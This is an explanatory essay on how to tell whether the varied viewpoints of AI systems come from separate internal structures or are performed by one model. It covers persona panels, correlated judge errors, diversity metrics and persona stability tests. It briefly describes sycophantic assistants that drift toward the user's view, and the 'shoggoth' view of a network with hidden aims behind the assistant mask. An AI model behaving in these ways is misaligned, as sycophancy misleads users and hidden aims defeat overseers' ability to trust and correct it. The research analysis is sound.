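# Telling genuine internal diversity in AI systems from diversity that is only performed

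## What internal diversity means and why outputs do not settle it

An AI system has internal diversity when distinct, separable structures inside it produce the different viewpoints it expresses. A viewpoint here is a recognisable pattern of judgements, values or ways of reasoning. If one shared process produces all the viewpoints, as when a single model plays several characters, the diversity is only performed. Readers of the output see several voices in either case. The difference matters because people now use language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, to represent the range of human opinion, to argue a problem through before answering it, and to check other models' work.

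Suppose a chemical plant's safety plan relies on a backup pump if the main cooling pump fails, but does not mention that both pumps draw power from the same circuit. A manager asks one language model to review the plan as five people: an engineer, a lawyer, an insurer, a shift worker and a professional sceptic. The five reviews read quite differently, but all of them approve the plan. How much should the five approvals increase the manager's confidence in it?

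Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer approves 90% of sound plans and 20% of flawed ones. One approval is then 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 times as likely for a sound plan as for a flawed one, so a manager who began at even odds should now put the chance of a flaw at about 18%. If all five reviewers approve and they make their mistakes independently, the ratios multiply to 4.5⁵, or about 1,845, and the chance of a flaw drops to roughly 0.05%. If the five reviews repeat a single judgement, the ratio stays at 4.5 and the chance of a flaw stays at 18%, even though the manager could have received the same five documents in both cases.

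### How one model produces five reviewers

A language model is a network of simple calculations whose behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model. The network uses the weights and the text so far to compute a second set of numbers, its activations, which are specific to that text. It then produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), the probability of the next token given all the earlier ones. A program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

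The model draws each token at random, and a setting called the temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. The network gives each candidate token a score z, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T). When T is near zero, the top-scoring token is chosen almost every time; a higher T gives the others a better chance. Two runs from the same prompt can therefore diverge at one word and reach opposite verdicts, even though only the random draw differs between them.

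Developers train such a model in two stages. In pre-training, the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of human writing, including plenty by engineers and insurers. In post-training, developers adjust the weights further so that the replies are helpful and safe, and in the voice of a default character, the assistant. A persona is any character that a model speaks as because of its instructions or training. The easiest way to set one is a system prompt, a passage that the operator places before the conversation. An instruction to be a cautious insurer changes the text that the network reads but none of its weights. Its effect can also fade. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that personas drift significantly within about eight turns of conversation.

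Five reviewers on one plan can be set up in different ways. The model may write all five reviews in a single conversation, so that the reviewers share the text as well as the weights. If the first four approve the plan, a fifth approval is a very natural continuation. A multi-persona interface, as Ghosh and colleagues use the term, shows a user several personas at once, typically all produced by the same model.

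Or the company may run five agents on one model, each in its own conversation with its own system prompt. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, studied a panel of this kind. A skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert, all running on GPT-5.5 Chat, read the same claim and evidence and argue for two rounds. A fixed rule then combines their verdicts.

Or the company may use five different models, each with its own weights. Their diversity is also a matter of degree. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) includes two judges that share a base model and the same further training, differing only in the random seed. Their weights differ, yet their errors correlate at 0.36 to 0.39, above the average of 0.24 between different models in the same comparison.

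### Five claims that people run together

Someone who calls a system's viewpoints "genuinely diverse" may mean any of the following.

1. The outputs vary. Answers differ in substance as well as in wording. To refute this, collect many answers and show that they come down to one judgement. On the verdict about the pumps the five reviewers already show no variety at all; only their reasons vary, and it would take other plans to find out whether they ever disagree.

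2. The viewpoints are stable across situations. The insurer stays cautious when the plan concerns a hospital instead of a plant, when the wording changes and when the manager pushes back. A change that ought not to matter, and that reverses the insurer's judgement, counts against this.

3. The network represents the viewpoints separately. Something in the activations goes with the insurer's way of judging and differs from what goes with the engineer's. The claim fails if the difference disappears on new topics, or if it turns out to follow the insurer's vocabulary. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, since the tool may have missed what was there.

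4. Those separate parts cause the viewpoints. If a researcher adds the insurer's pattern to the activations (steering), the insurer's judgements should appear; if the researcher removes it (ablation), they should go while the engineer's remain. The claim fails if nothing happens, or if everything degrades alike.

5. The viewpoints fail independently. The share of plans that two reviewers both misjudge equals the product of their separate error rates. That product is the independence baseline, and joint errors in excess of it, which are correlated failures, refute the claim.

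Claim 4 implies claim 3, because a part has to exist before it can cause anything. But claim 3 can be true without claim 4, since a network may carry a readable trace of a viewpoint that nothing later in the computation uses. Claim 2, when made about several viewpoints at once, implies claim 1 wherever those viewpoints disagree. There are almost no other implications among the claims.

Sampling temperature alone can produce claim 1 without claim 2. So can an assistant's tendency to agree with its users. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) starts from the known tendency of post-trained assistants to drift towards whatever view the user expresses. The answers are then diverse across users, but each user gets their own view back. The paper describes this as pluralism in the marginal distribution of outputs, taken over everyone, but not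 in the conditional distribution, given what one person has just said. In a small trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both tended to follow the user on contested questions and scored low on whether the revision rested on reasons. An insurer persona that turns optimistic as soon as the manager sounds impatient would be another example.

Inferring structure (claim 3) from behaviour (claims 1 and 2) needs more care than it usually gets. Claim 3 is always true in a trivial sense, because different prompts give different activations. A pocket calculator also passes through different states when it adds 2 and 3 and when it adds 40 and 50, but it has only one adder. Claim 3 has content only if the structure recurs across topics and can change on its own. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of network activity that control character traits in a model, which is the kind of evidence that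 claims 3 and 4 need. Even this evidence is open to dispute, because a trait is not the same as a viewpoint. If the insurer is just a more cautious version of the engineer, the model can produce both positions without having a separate part for each.

Developers have tried both routes to the same outputs. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method, Modular Pluralism, in which a base model works with separate models for different communities and a further model summarises the results. The newer method trains a single small model to produce the range of perspectives directly. A reader who saw only a balanced answer could not tell which kind of system wrote it. Accuracy can also fail to distinguish models that apply different values. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), which studies models that make decisions on behalf of organisations, reports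 that in one domain models had similar output accuracy but very different scores for process alignment, so accuracy did not show which organisation's values a model was applying.

Claim 5 can hold, at least in part, with no separate structure whatever. Take one model, one prompt and a temperature above zero, and let p(x) be the chance that a single run misjudges plan x. Two runs are separate draws, so both go wrong on that plan with probability p(x)². Averaged over plans, this comes to

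E[p²] = (E[p])² + Var(p).

The first term is the independence baseline. The second, the variance of p across plans, is the excess over that baseline. If the model has the same one-in-five chance of misjudging every plan, the variance is zero and its errors look perfectly independent. If it always misjudges the same fifth of the plans and only those, the variance is 0.16 and every error is shared. Both models have an error rate of 20%, and neither has a second viewpoint.

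Noise of this kind is useful, but only up to a point. A majority vote over many runs corrects the errors on plans where p(x) is below one half, but settles on the wrong answer where p(x) is above one half. Persona prompts can sometimes do a little better than repeating one prompt, or at least differ among themselves. In *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026), personas judged the similarity of stories, and one group had an error correlation of 0.388, against 0.461 for another. The personas in the first group generally did worse individually but better by majority vote. Prompts alone can therefore move a system some way towards claim 5, though a correlation of 0.388 is still far from independence.

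Separate parts do not guarantee independent failures either. Five different models clearly meet claims 3 and 4, since each has its own weights and those weights produce its answers. But *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine different models was worth only about 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong together on 51 of roughly a thousand items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that adding an auditor from another model family did not reduce shared errors. A company that replaces its five personas with models from five vendors therefore gains structural diversity, but may do little to reduce the errors they share.

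### One network playing roles

Shanahan and colleagues make their case with the game of twenty questions, in which a user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. A person would choose an object and keep to it, but the model produces each answer as it goes, keeping it consistent with the earlier ones. When the user gives up, the model names an object. If the user then regenerates that reply, the model sometimes names a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well, which could not happen if it had settled on one at the start.

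They think of characters in the same way. At every point there is a distribution over all the characters that could have written the text so far, which they call a superposition, and each new sentence narrows it. On this reading, the model does not pick one persona to speak for, and it has no true voice underneath. For the safety plan, this predicts that if the manager asks the insurer which consideration decided the matter and then regenerates the reply, the decisive consideration may change. The manager should also be able to talk the insurer into becoming someone else, because only the conversation holds the character in place.

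This account commits to less than people often assume. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether characters have explicit representations inside the network, so their view leaves claim 3 open. They discuss base models, which have only been pre-trained, and say it is unclear how further training affects the metaphor. They note that an agent could get round the twenty-questions problem by writing its object down in a hidden monologue. Reasoning models could do this in the reasoning trace they write while working towards an answer.

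Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) update the role-play reading in *The Persona Selection Model*. In their version, pre-training teaches a network to simulate many personas, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. They cite evidence that patterns of activation for traits such as sycophancy carry over from pre-training, and that injecting those patterns changes how the assistant behaves. This version therefore fits fairly well with claims 3 and 4, at least for traits, but it gives no reason to expect claim 5. Marks and colleagues explain why with the example of a character in a story who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have meant him to be wrong, or may believe it too, in which case the other characters are unlikely to correct him.

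One of their experiments bears directly on the five reviewers. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user promises to flip a coin and assign a task the model prefers if it lands heads, or a harmful one if it lands tails, and let the model continue the user's sentence. It wrote heads 88% of the time and tails 1%. Across fifty variants of the text, the post-trained model leaned towards the preferred task, while the pre-trained model behind it typically stayed near even. The assistant's preferences showed even when the model was writing the user's words, so they may also show in what it writes as the insurer and the sceptic.

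Marks and colleagues leave open how complete this picture is. On what they call the operating-system view, the network is a neutral engine and all goals belong to the characters it runs. On the "shoggoth" view, at the other extreme and named after an alien creature from horror fiction, the network has its own aims and wears the assistant as a mask. In between, a simple mechanism might route each conversation to whichever persona served training best. The five approvals look the same on all three views, but on the shoggoth view a single agent with its own aims may have given all of them.

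### One network containing several perspectives

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, confidently make the opposing case that a reasoning model contains a "society of thought", a conversation among distinct perspectives that question and correct one another. They base this on a study of two reasoning models by Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*. Their strongest argument is that the models' questioning and changes of perspective increased even though developers rewarded only correct answers and did not train the models to argue with themselves. These habits therefore presumably contribute something to accuracy. Evans and colleagues add that priming the models for conversation improved their results, and that much work on human reasoning treats it as a social process that people also carry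 on in their own heads.

If the internal diversity is genuine, we should expect three results that we would not expect from role-play. Suppressing the internal disagreement should lower accuracy on hard problems. Social scientists' findings about hierarchy, division of labour and deliberate dissent in human teams should apply to the design of models. And the five reviewers should do better if they argue, because one will catch what another has missed.

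Ji's panel partly tests the last of these, and the result is unfavourable. The agents' second-round arguments were very close to their first-round ones, and the changes in verdict looked mostly like a shift in how readily the panel accepted a claim. But Ji's roles came from prompts, whereas Evans and colleagues describe perspectives that training brings out within a single trace, so the poor result for prompted roles is only weak evidence against trained perspectives.

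The two readings are also closer than they seem. Kim and colleagues define a society of thought as "text generation that simulates social exchange among multiple perspectives". A single author writing a good quarrel between two characters would meet that definition, and writing it might even help the author think. The two readings still differ on how different the voices are internally. One voice correcting another doesn't settle this, since that will happen whenever p(x) is neither zero nor one. A voice that reliably gets right what the others reliably get wrong would be stronger evidence of internal difference.

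### Which claim matters for which purpose

Representing people's views fairly depends mostly on claims 1 and 2. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguish three kinds of pluralism that people might want from a model, and define each by the model's responses. An Overton-pluralistic model answers a question with the whole set of reasonable answers. (The Overton window is the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time.) A steerably pluralistic model, given an attribute such as a culture or a school of thought, produces a response that faithfully reflects it. A distributionally pluralistic model is as likely to give any particular response as a chosen population is. Asked about the plant, the first would lay out every reasonable opinion of the plan, the second would argue as an insurer on request, and the third would approve about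 as often, over many runs, as real reviewers do.

None of this requires separate parts. Steerable pluralism does depend on claim 2, because a perspective that gives way under pressure is hardly faithful. *Whose Alignment?* also requires evidence that the model decides by the policy in question and has not merely learned to match its results. For distributional pluralism, by contrast, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) names two widely used tests, OpinionsQA and GlobalOpinionsQA, and both compare a model's outputs with survey answers. Even critics of the programme argue mostly about outputs. In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) would confine pluralism to surface conventions and legitimate trade-offs, with fixed minimum standards of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and one can check most of this from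 what a model writes.

If the purpose is better reasoning, the measure is whether answers improve, and users can benefit without knowing why they improved. Compared with a single-agent reference, Ji's panel was 8.5 points more accurate on one benchmark and 4.4 points less accurate on another. The reference was a different model, GPT-5 mini, so these figures do not isolate the effect of debate. With a stronger reference, the 8.5-point gain became a small loss. Showing that diversity caused a gain requires an intervention that changes the diversity and keeps everything else fixed.

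Claims 3 and 4 matter most to people who must rely on a system in situations where nobody has tested it. Tests of variety, stability and shared error cover only a sample of inputs. Knowing which structure produces a viewpoint gives some reason to expect that viewpoint on other inputs, and a way to notice when it has disappeared.

Protection against shared error needs claim 5, and the other four are poor substitutes. Ji then had the three persona prompts automatically and repeatedly rewritten to find wording that would fix the panel's mistakes. One version of the skeptic helped somewhat, but the panel stayed wrong on 49 of 120 test items under every wording tried. A panel that shares a model and its evidence can average out sampling noise, as Ji points out, but cannot supply a source that none of its members has. If the model behind the five reviewers does not recognize that the two pumps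 share one circuit, a sterner insurer will probably not help, but a reviewer with the wiring diagram might.

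## Measuring how varied the outputs are

The easiest way to test a claim of diverse viewpoints is to ask the system the same question many times and measure how much the answers differ. This requires no access to the network's internals, but it directly tests only the first of the five claims, that the outputs vary. The result also depends heavily on what the tester counts as a difference.

### Prompts, samples and settings

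The tester first needs prompts with more than one good answer. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) sorts prompts by whether the wording leaves something unspecified and whether the valid answers form a finite list. "Write a short story about a well-known chemist" doesn't specify the chemist, and the tester can check the names against a reference list. "Prove that there are infinitely many primes" leaves nothing unspecified, but at least 200 proofs are known, so the tester has to group the answers into kinds of proof before counting them. The safety plan with the two pumps would be a poor choice because it contains a real flaw, so disagreement about whether to approve it would partly reflect error. A plan on which competent reviewers disagree would be better.

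The sampling settings have to be the same for every system. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) drew fifty answers per prompt from each model, using a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9. This top-p setting limits sampling to the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. Each answer should come from a fresh conversation, so that earlier answers cannot influence it. With a panel of personas, the tester also needs several answers from each persona to distinguish differences between personas from random variation.

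### Words, meanings and effective numbers

The simplest scores compare words. Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences in a set of answers, divided by the total number of n-word sequences. Self-BLEU measures how many of each answer's short word sequences also occur in the other answers, then averages the results, so a high value means repetition.

Both measures can score answers that agree as more varied than answers that disagree. "I approve the plan" and "I reject the plan" contain eight words in total, five of them distinct, so their Distinct-1 is 0.63. "The backup pump makes this safe" and "Approved, since a second unit takes over" share no words and score 1.0, although they give the same verdict for the same reason.

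Embeddings come closer to comparing what answers mean. A separate network, called an embedding model, turns each answer into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Testers usually compare two lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and near 0 if they are unrelated. The embedding model works from the finished text, not from the activations of the model under test.

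However, average similarity doesn't show how similarity varies within a set of outputs. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that a set with one dominant idea and a few real alternatives can have the same average as a set of mild rephrasings.

The Vendi score keeps more of the shape. Put the pairwise similarities of n answers into an n × n table K, with ones on the diagonal. Divide every entry by n and compute the eigenvalues λ₁ … λₙ of the result. They add up to 1 and show how the set divides among independent directions. The score is

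VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ),

where zero eigenvalues contribute nothing. It can be read as an effective number of different answers. Suppose that two of four answers are identical remarks about the pumps, the other two are identical remarks about fire exits, and the similarity between the pairs is 0. K/4 then has eigenvalues ½, ½, 0 and 0, and the score is exp(ln 2) = 2. Four identical answers would score 1, and four unrelated ones would score 4.

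Real answers to one prompt are always related, though. Schaeffer and colleagues found that two answers to the same prompt typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.7 even when their ideas differ, largely because they share a topic, length and style. With 0.7 in place of 0 in the example, the nonzero eigenvalues become 0.85 and 0.15, and the score drops to 1.53. Fifty answers with different ideas and a similarity of 0.7 between every pair would score only about 5.8, roughly the same as six unrelated groups of duplicates. A Vendi score computed from embeddings therefore means little by itself, but it is useful for comparing two systems on the same prompt, with the same number of answers and the same embedding model.

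Schaeffer and colleagues use a closely related measure, the effective rank, which subtracts the average embedding before applying a similar formula. Subtracting the average removes what all the answers share, but the effective rank also ignores how small the remaining differences are. The researchers asked 15 models for metaphors about twelve topics. Time was the least diverse topic by average similarity within each model, but one of the most diverse by effective rank and a second measure that counts directions. Four-fifths of the answers compared time to a river, and the small differences that remained pointed in many directions.

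### The river and the weaver

In the best-known result on this subject, Jiang and colleagues asked each of 25 models fifty times for a metaphor about time, then plotted the embeddings of the 1,250 answers in two dimensions. They saw two groups, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver.

In a test with 100 open-ended prompts taken from real conversations, fifty answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models of the Qwen family once produced the same social-media motto word for word.

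Schaeffer and colleagues' findings do not support the two clusters, which one version of the original paper more cautiously calls two prominent regions in the projection. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own data, the two plotted dimensions hold only 25–41% of the variance. They also obtained 2,150 answers from 43 of the original study's models and applied three clustering methods, which found four groups, five groups and more than forty. When they had a language model label what each answer compared time to, 90.2% of the answers included a river and only 3.3% included anything to do with weaving. The correction removes the second cluster and leaves the answers, if anything, more uniform than two equal clusters would be.

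The similarity figures need a baseline. Jiang and colleagues report a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2 for random pairs of answers, mostly to different prompts, but offer this only as a reference for the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues use a stricter baseline of paired answers that express different ideas in response to the same prompt. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs exceed 0.8, depending on the test for whether two ideas differ. The original study's pairs exceed 0.8 about two to three times as often. They are therefore more similar than the stricter baseline, but by much less than the comparison with random pairs suggests.

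Neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a few answers from people online, but set them aside because they suspected that language models had written most of them. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that makes the same comparison may simply be imitating them well.

### Counting claims instead of comparing texts

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measure diversity without similarity scores. They gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics. A language model split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million separate claims, and a program grouped claims that imply one another, so that a paraphrase should not count as a new claim. Their score, Hill–Shannon diversity, is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of claims in group i. The Vendi score reduces to this when any two items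 are either identical or unrelated, and the two pairs of duplicates again score 2.

Samples of equal size understate how much more varied a model with many rare claims is than a repetitive one, because rare claims take longer to appear. Wright and colleagues therefore estimate how complete each sample is, mainly from the number of claims that occur only once. If 200 of 1,000 claims occur only once, roughly a fifth of the claims the model would write next are not yet in the sample. They then reduce each model's sample until it is only as complete as the least complete one.

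By this measure, newer models were more diverse than older ones in every family except Qwen. The highest-scoring model, GPT-5, averaged 2,621 effective claims per topic, while a set of up to forty web pages from an ordinary search averaged 3,110. Models scored higher when given web text as a source, and small models scored higher than large ones. The score counts false claims as well as true ones, so small models could have scored higher partly because they made up more claims.

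Schaeffer and colleagues found no such improvement with time. The mostly newer models they tested had an average within-model similarity of 0.805, about what the Hivemind study had reported. This is compatible with the result from Wright and colleagues, who varied the request and counted facts, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues repeated each request word for word and compared whole answers. A model can produce more facts about a topic than its predecessor and still respond to any one request in much the same way every time.

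### When the score rises and the ideas do not

The choice of measure also changes what a persona prompt seems to achieve. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor. The strongest, which told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, raised the effective rank of the pooled answers from 43.7 to 120.2. But when a language model sorted the answers by core idea, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a change the researchers could not distinguish from chance.

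The most common idea's share of the classifiable answers did fall under the strongest rewordings, from 48% to about 35%. But the share of answers that the labelling model could not classify roughly doubled, which makes both results hard to interpret. The poet prompt certainly made the answers differ more in form, but it is much less clear that it made them differ more in meaning.

None of the scores so far depends on whether an answer makes sense. A model that wrote random words would score close to the maximum on Distinct-n. Replacing the persona with gibberish is therefore a useful control. The gibberish may change the model's usual answer and could raise Distinct-n or embedding distance almost as much as a serious persona prompt. If it does, the insurer's outlook is not what raised the score.

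Comparing a model's outputs with human text gives some protection. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) uses a score called MAUVE, which runs from 0 to 1. The score falls when a model writes things that people rarely write, and equally when it never writes things that people do.

### Personas that converge

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, tested whether a group of personas varies the way a group of people does. They wrote 1,144 personas, each with up to 26 attributes such as age, occupation and politics, and had eight models answer a 44-item personality questionnaire as each persona. They compared the answers with those of 2,058 people, using three measures. Coverage is the share of human participants whose answers are close to those of at least one persona. The Hopkins statistic is about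 0.5 when answers are scattered at random and approaches 1 as they clump together. Local dimensionality estimates the number of independent ways in which neighbouring answers vary. They also gave the models moral questions, but did not compare those answers with people's.

Three of the eight models show how far these measures can disagree.

| | Coverage | Hopkins statistic | Dimensionality, personality | Dimensionality, moral questions |
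|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 15.1 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 45.3 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 42.6 |

Qwen3-4B covers most of the human range but varies in only half as many ways as people do. MiniMax-M2-Her, a model built for role-play, would look like the best of the eight if coverage were not measured, but almost all of its personas lie outside the human range. CoSER-Llama-8B gave the neutral middle answer to 83.7% of the personality items, yet had the highest dimensionality of any model on the moral questions. Xiao and colleagues call the general pattern persona collapse. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 did not bring the simulated crowds close to the human one.

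Personas can also differ too much. The models that most faithfully followed their assigned traits also exaggerated them, so that personas high in a trait and personas low in it were more than six standard deviations apart. Psychologists call a difference of two standard deviations huge. In a review panel, an insurer who objects to everything and an engineer who objects to nothing would produce reviews that vary a great deal but are of little use.

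Xiao and colleagues also measured how much of the variation came from the personas. Each persona wrote three self-introductions, and the researchers calculated the share of the variation in language that was between personas rather than among one persona's three attempts. The share ranged from 0.17 to 0.51 and was below one half in seven of the eight models. In those seven, most of the variation would have appeared even if a single persona had introduced itself repeatedly.

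Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, report a similarly named effect, persona manifold collapse, but they measure it inside the network. Their "representations" are the model's final-layer activations, averaged over each persona's responses to a fixed set of questions. They started with personas defined by age and gender, then added education, decision style and background. In one large Qwen model, the average distance between personas fell from 14.38 to 5.90 (a figure caption gives 5.41), although the extra detail ought to have separated them.

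This evidence reflects internal structure more directly than any output score, but activations recorded while a model writes also reflect the words it is writing, so the distances may have shrunk partly because the answers had become more alike. The outputs themselves failed to track human differences. If two demographic groups of real people disagreed strongly, the matching personas should have too, but when GPT-4o judged how likeable websites were, the correlation between human and persona disagreement was −0.37.

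### What post-training does to variety

Many researchers blame post-training for this uniformity, and there is a plausible mechanism. Kang and colleagues put much the same idea as the superposition of characters into a formula, in which a base model's reply u to a context c is a mixture over possible speakers z:

P(u | c) = Σ P(u | c, z) P(z | c), summed over all z.

If the context c gives little information about the speaker z, the distribution P(z | c) is broad and the replies vary widely. Post-training shifts this distribution towards the assistant, so the speaker stays nearly the same whatever the context.

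Kang and colleagues had seven base models and the instruction-tuned version of each (post-trained to follow requests as an assistant) write a person's next turn in a conversation. They compared the probability each model gave to its own text with the probability it gave to what the person had really written. The two should be about equal for a good model of human writing. They were nearly equal for the base models, but the instruction-tuned models gave their own text a much higher probability than the human text. Kang and colleagues conclude that base models also keep more of the diversity of human dialogue, in vocabulary, in meaning and in what people use their turns to do.

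The comparison is imperfect because the instruction-tuned models were also told to play the user, while the base models just continued the dialogue. Base models also sometimes drift off topic, which can look like variety. Kang and colleagues got their best overall results by having a base model write several candidates and an instruction-tuned model choose one.

Further training on role-play does not reliably restore lost variety. Xiao and colleagues compared Qwen3-32B with HER-32B, a version trained further for role-play. Coverage of the human range fell from 0.64 to 0.38, and they conclude that such training makes the collapse worse. On their other two measures, though, HER-32B was slightly closer to people than Qwen3-32B was. Post-training also does not always hold variety at the same low level, because the newer models that did better in Wright and colleagues' count of claims had all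 been post-trained.

### Variety that a prompt can bring back

If post-training only made some answers less likely, models should still give them when asked the right way. Kirsten and colleagues tested this by comparing ten models' default answers with the answers they gave under pressure. By default, ten requests for a story about a well-known member of some profession produced an average of 1.9 to 4 different valid names, depending on the model. Ten requests for a proof that there are infinitely many primes produced Euclid's proof every time. Raising the temperature did little to increase the variety.

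They then asked repeatedly for a new answer while ruling out all the earlier ones. In the most extreme case, the default outputs had only 1% of the variety that this procedure recovered. Ordinary follow-up requests for alternatives worked about as well over ten answers. A list of excluded names doesn't indicate which other names exist, so the new ones must have come from the network itself. Pressing for new names also led to failures. About 22% of the rounds added no valid name, and 71% of the names from one model, Qwen 2.5, were invalid.

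Other methods put part of the variety into the prompt. In *Breaking Homogeneity*, Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026) searched for sets of personas whose descriptions lie far apart in embedding space and gave them to an unchanged model, Gemma-4-31B. On a task that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, response diversity was 78.8% higher than with the plain prompt, and 98.5% of the answers remained valid. Choosing personas for their distance from one another rather than their detail may explain why variety rose here but fell with Bhattacharyya and colleagues' more detailed personas.

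Jiang and colleagues tried min-p, a sampling rule that adapts to how confident the model is, but 61.2% of the pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. They took this as a reason to look at training as well. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that min-p increases diversity, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods.

None of these interventions changed the weights. Since the variety score can double or triple while the network stays the same, it cannot be a count of the separate structures inside the network. High variety therefore does not prove internal diversity, and low variety does not rule it out, because post-training or the sampling settings may just favour one of many answers the network could still give. Recovering the other answers shows that the network can produce them, but not that it has a separate part for each, since a single process could list many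 chemists.

The manager with five approvals could borrow the exclusion method by repeatedly asking the same model for an objection that nobody has raised yet. If the model mentions the shared circuit on the twelfth request, it was able to find the flaw, but its default answers left it out. If it never mentions the circuit, either it cannot recognise the flaw or the requests were not good enough to bring it out, and the manager cannot tell which by counting the answers.

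## Testing whether a viewpoint holds beyond its prompt

Even if the five reviews vary widely, the manager does not know whether the insurer persona would judge the next plan as an insurer would. The second of the five claims is that a viewpoint is stable across situations, and a tester can check it without access to the model's internals. Five kinds of test are useful because each rules out a simpler explanation of why the persona sounded like an insurer. In every test, the tester should also put the same questions to the model with no persona. If the model gives the same answer without the persona, that answer is not evidence of an insurer's viewpoint.

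### Rewording the question

The tester writes several versions of each question that mean the same thing, such as whether the insurer would approve the plan, whether the plant should go ahead with it, and whether anything in it should delay the start. If the verdict changes with the wording, the insurer was responding to the wording rather than to the plan.

Random sampling also reverses verdicts, so the tester needs a baseline for how often runs on the same wording disagree. If the insurer approves a borderline plan with probability p, two runs on identical wording disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 42% when p is 0.7. If two wordings have approval probabilities p₁ and p₂, disagreement between them exceeds the average disagreement within them by exactly (p₁ − p₂)². At 0.9 and 0.5, runs on different wordings disagree 50% of the time and repeats of one wording disagree 34% of the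 time on average, so only the 16-point difference comes from the wording.

Differences between personas need the same correction. In *Beyond Alignment*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five agents answer 223 questions from the World Values Survey as people from Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand. They measured the average distance between each pair of agents' answers on a scale from 0 (identical) to 100 (as far apart as the options allow). When one model ran all five agents, the score ranged from 20.4 to 36.1 across 18 models. The majority answers of real respondents in those countries scored 44.1.

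A check on sampling randomness alone gave scores of 7.0 to 15.2, so Xu and colleagues conclude that the models' real differences are probably smaller than they look. The correction may be modest, though, because independent noise adds to the square of a distance like this one. A team that scores 25 with noise of 10 would still score about 23 without the noise.

### Subjects and choices outside the prompt

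Next, the tester asks about subjects that the persona prompt does not mention. If the insurer's prompt covers accidents and liability, the tester might ask about a hospital's staffing or the order in which to replace old equipment. If the caution disappears, the prompt supplied a vocabulary for one subject but no general way of judging. The tester should write down predictions beforehand and base them on the viewpoint rather than on how real insurers behave, since real insurers may not be cautious about everything.

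Choices are a harder test of a viewpoint than stated opinions. If the prompt describes the insurer as cautious and the insurer then calls itself cautious, the model may only be repeating the prompt. A harder test could have each reviewer, including the insurer, divide 100 inspection hours among the pumps, the wiring, the alarms and the staff training, and then deal with whatever goes wrong in the part it neglected.

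In *Imperfectly Imperfect*, Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026) compared self-description with performance by giving the same tests to 473 adults and to simulated personas in seven runs on four models. Each persona's prompt stated its demographics, its personality traits, how much it enjoys effortful thinking, and, on a scale from 0 to 4, its level of cognitive reflection (the tendency to check a first intuition). The assigned values accounted for 74% to 96% of the variation in the personas' answers to the trait questionnaires, but these questionnaires cover exactly what the prompt states.

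The reflection tests use questions with a tempting wrong answer, such as how much dirt there is in a hole three feet deep, wide and long. Many people answer 27 cubic feet, but a hole contains no dirt. In all four runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, every persona answered every question correctly, including those assigned the lowest reflection. In the other three runs, 49% to 85% of the personas got full marks, compared with fewer than 10% of people.

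An average can hide this. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the tempting answer 33.3% of the time on one of the two tests, the same as the estimated rate for people who had not seen the questions before. But half its personas made no mistakes, and only 20% scored two or three out of four, compared with 73% of people. Scores on the two tests correlate at 0.36 among people but at 0.88 to 0.97 among the personas in the three runs that varied. The assigned level tended to make a persona do either well or badly on both tests, whereas people vary by degrees and often rank differently from one test to the other.

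Turning off reasoning in Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro removed most of their tempting errors, which is odd because further thought removes such errors in people. Perhaps a model needs its reasoning to work out which mistake an unreflective person would make. The error would then be a deliberate performance, but Weatherhead and colleagues did not test this.

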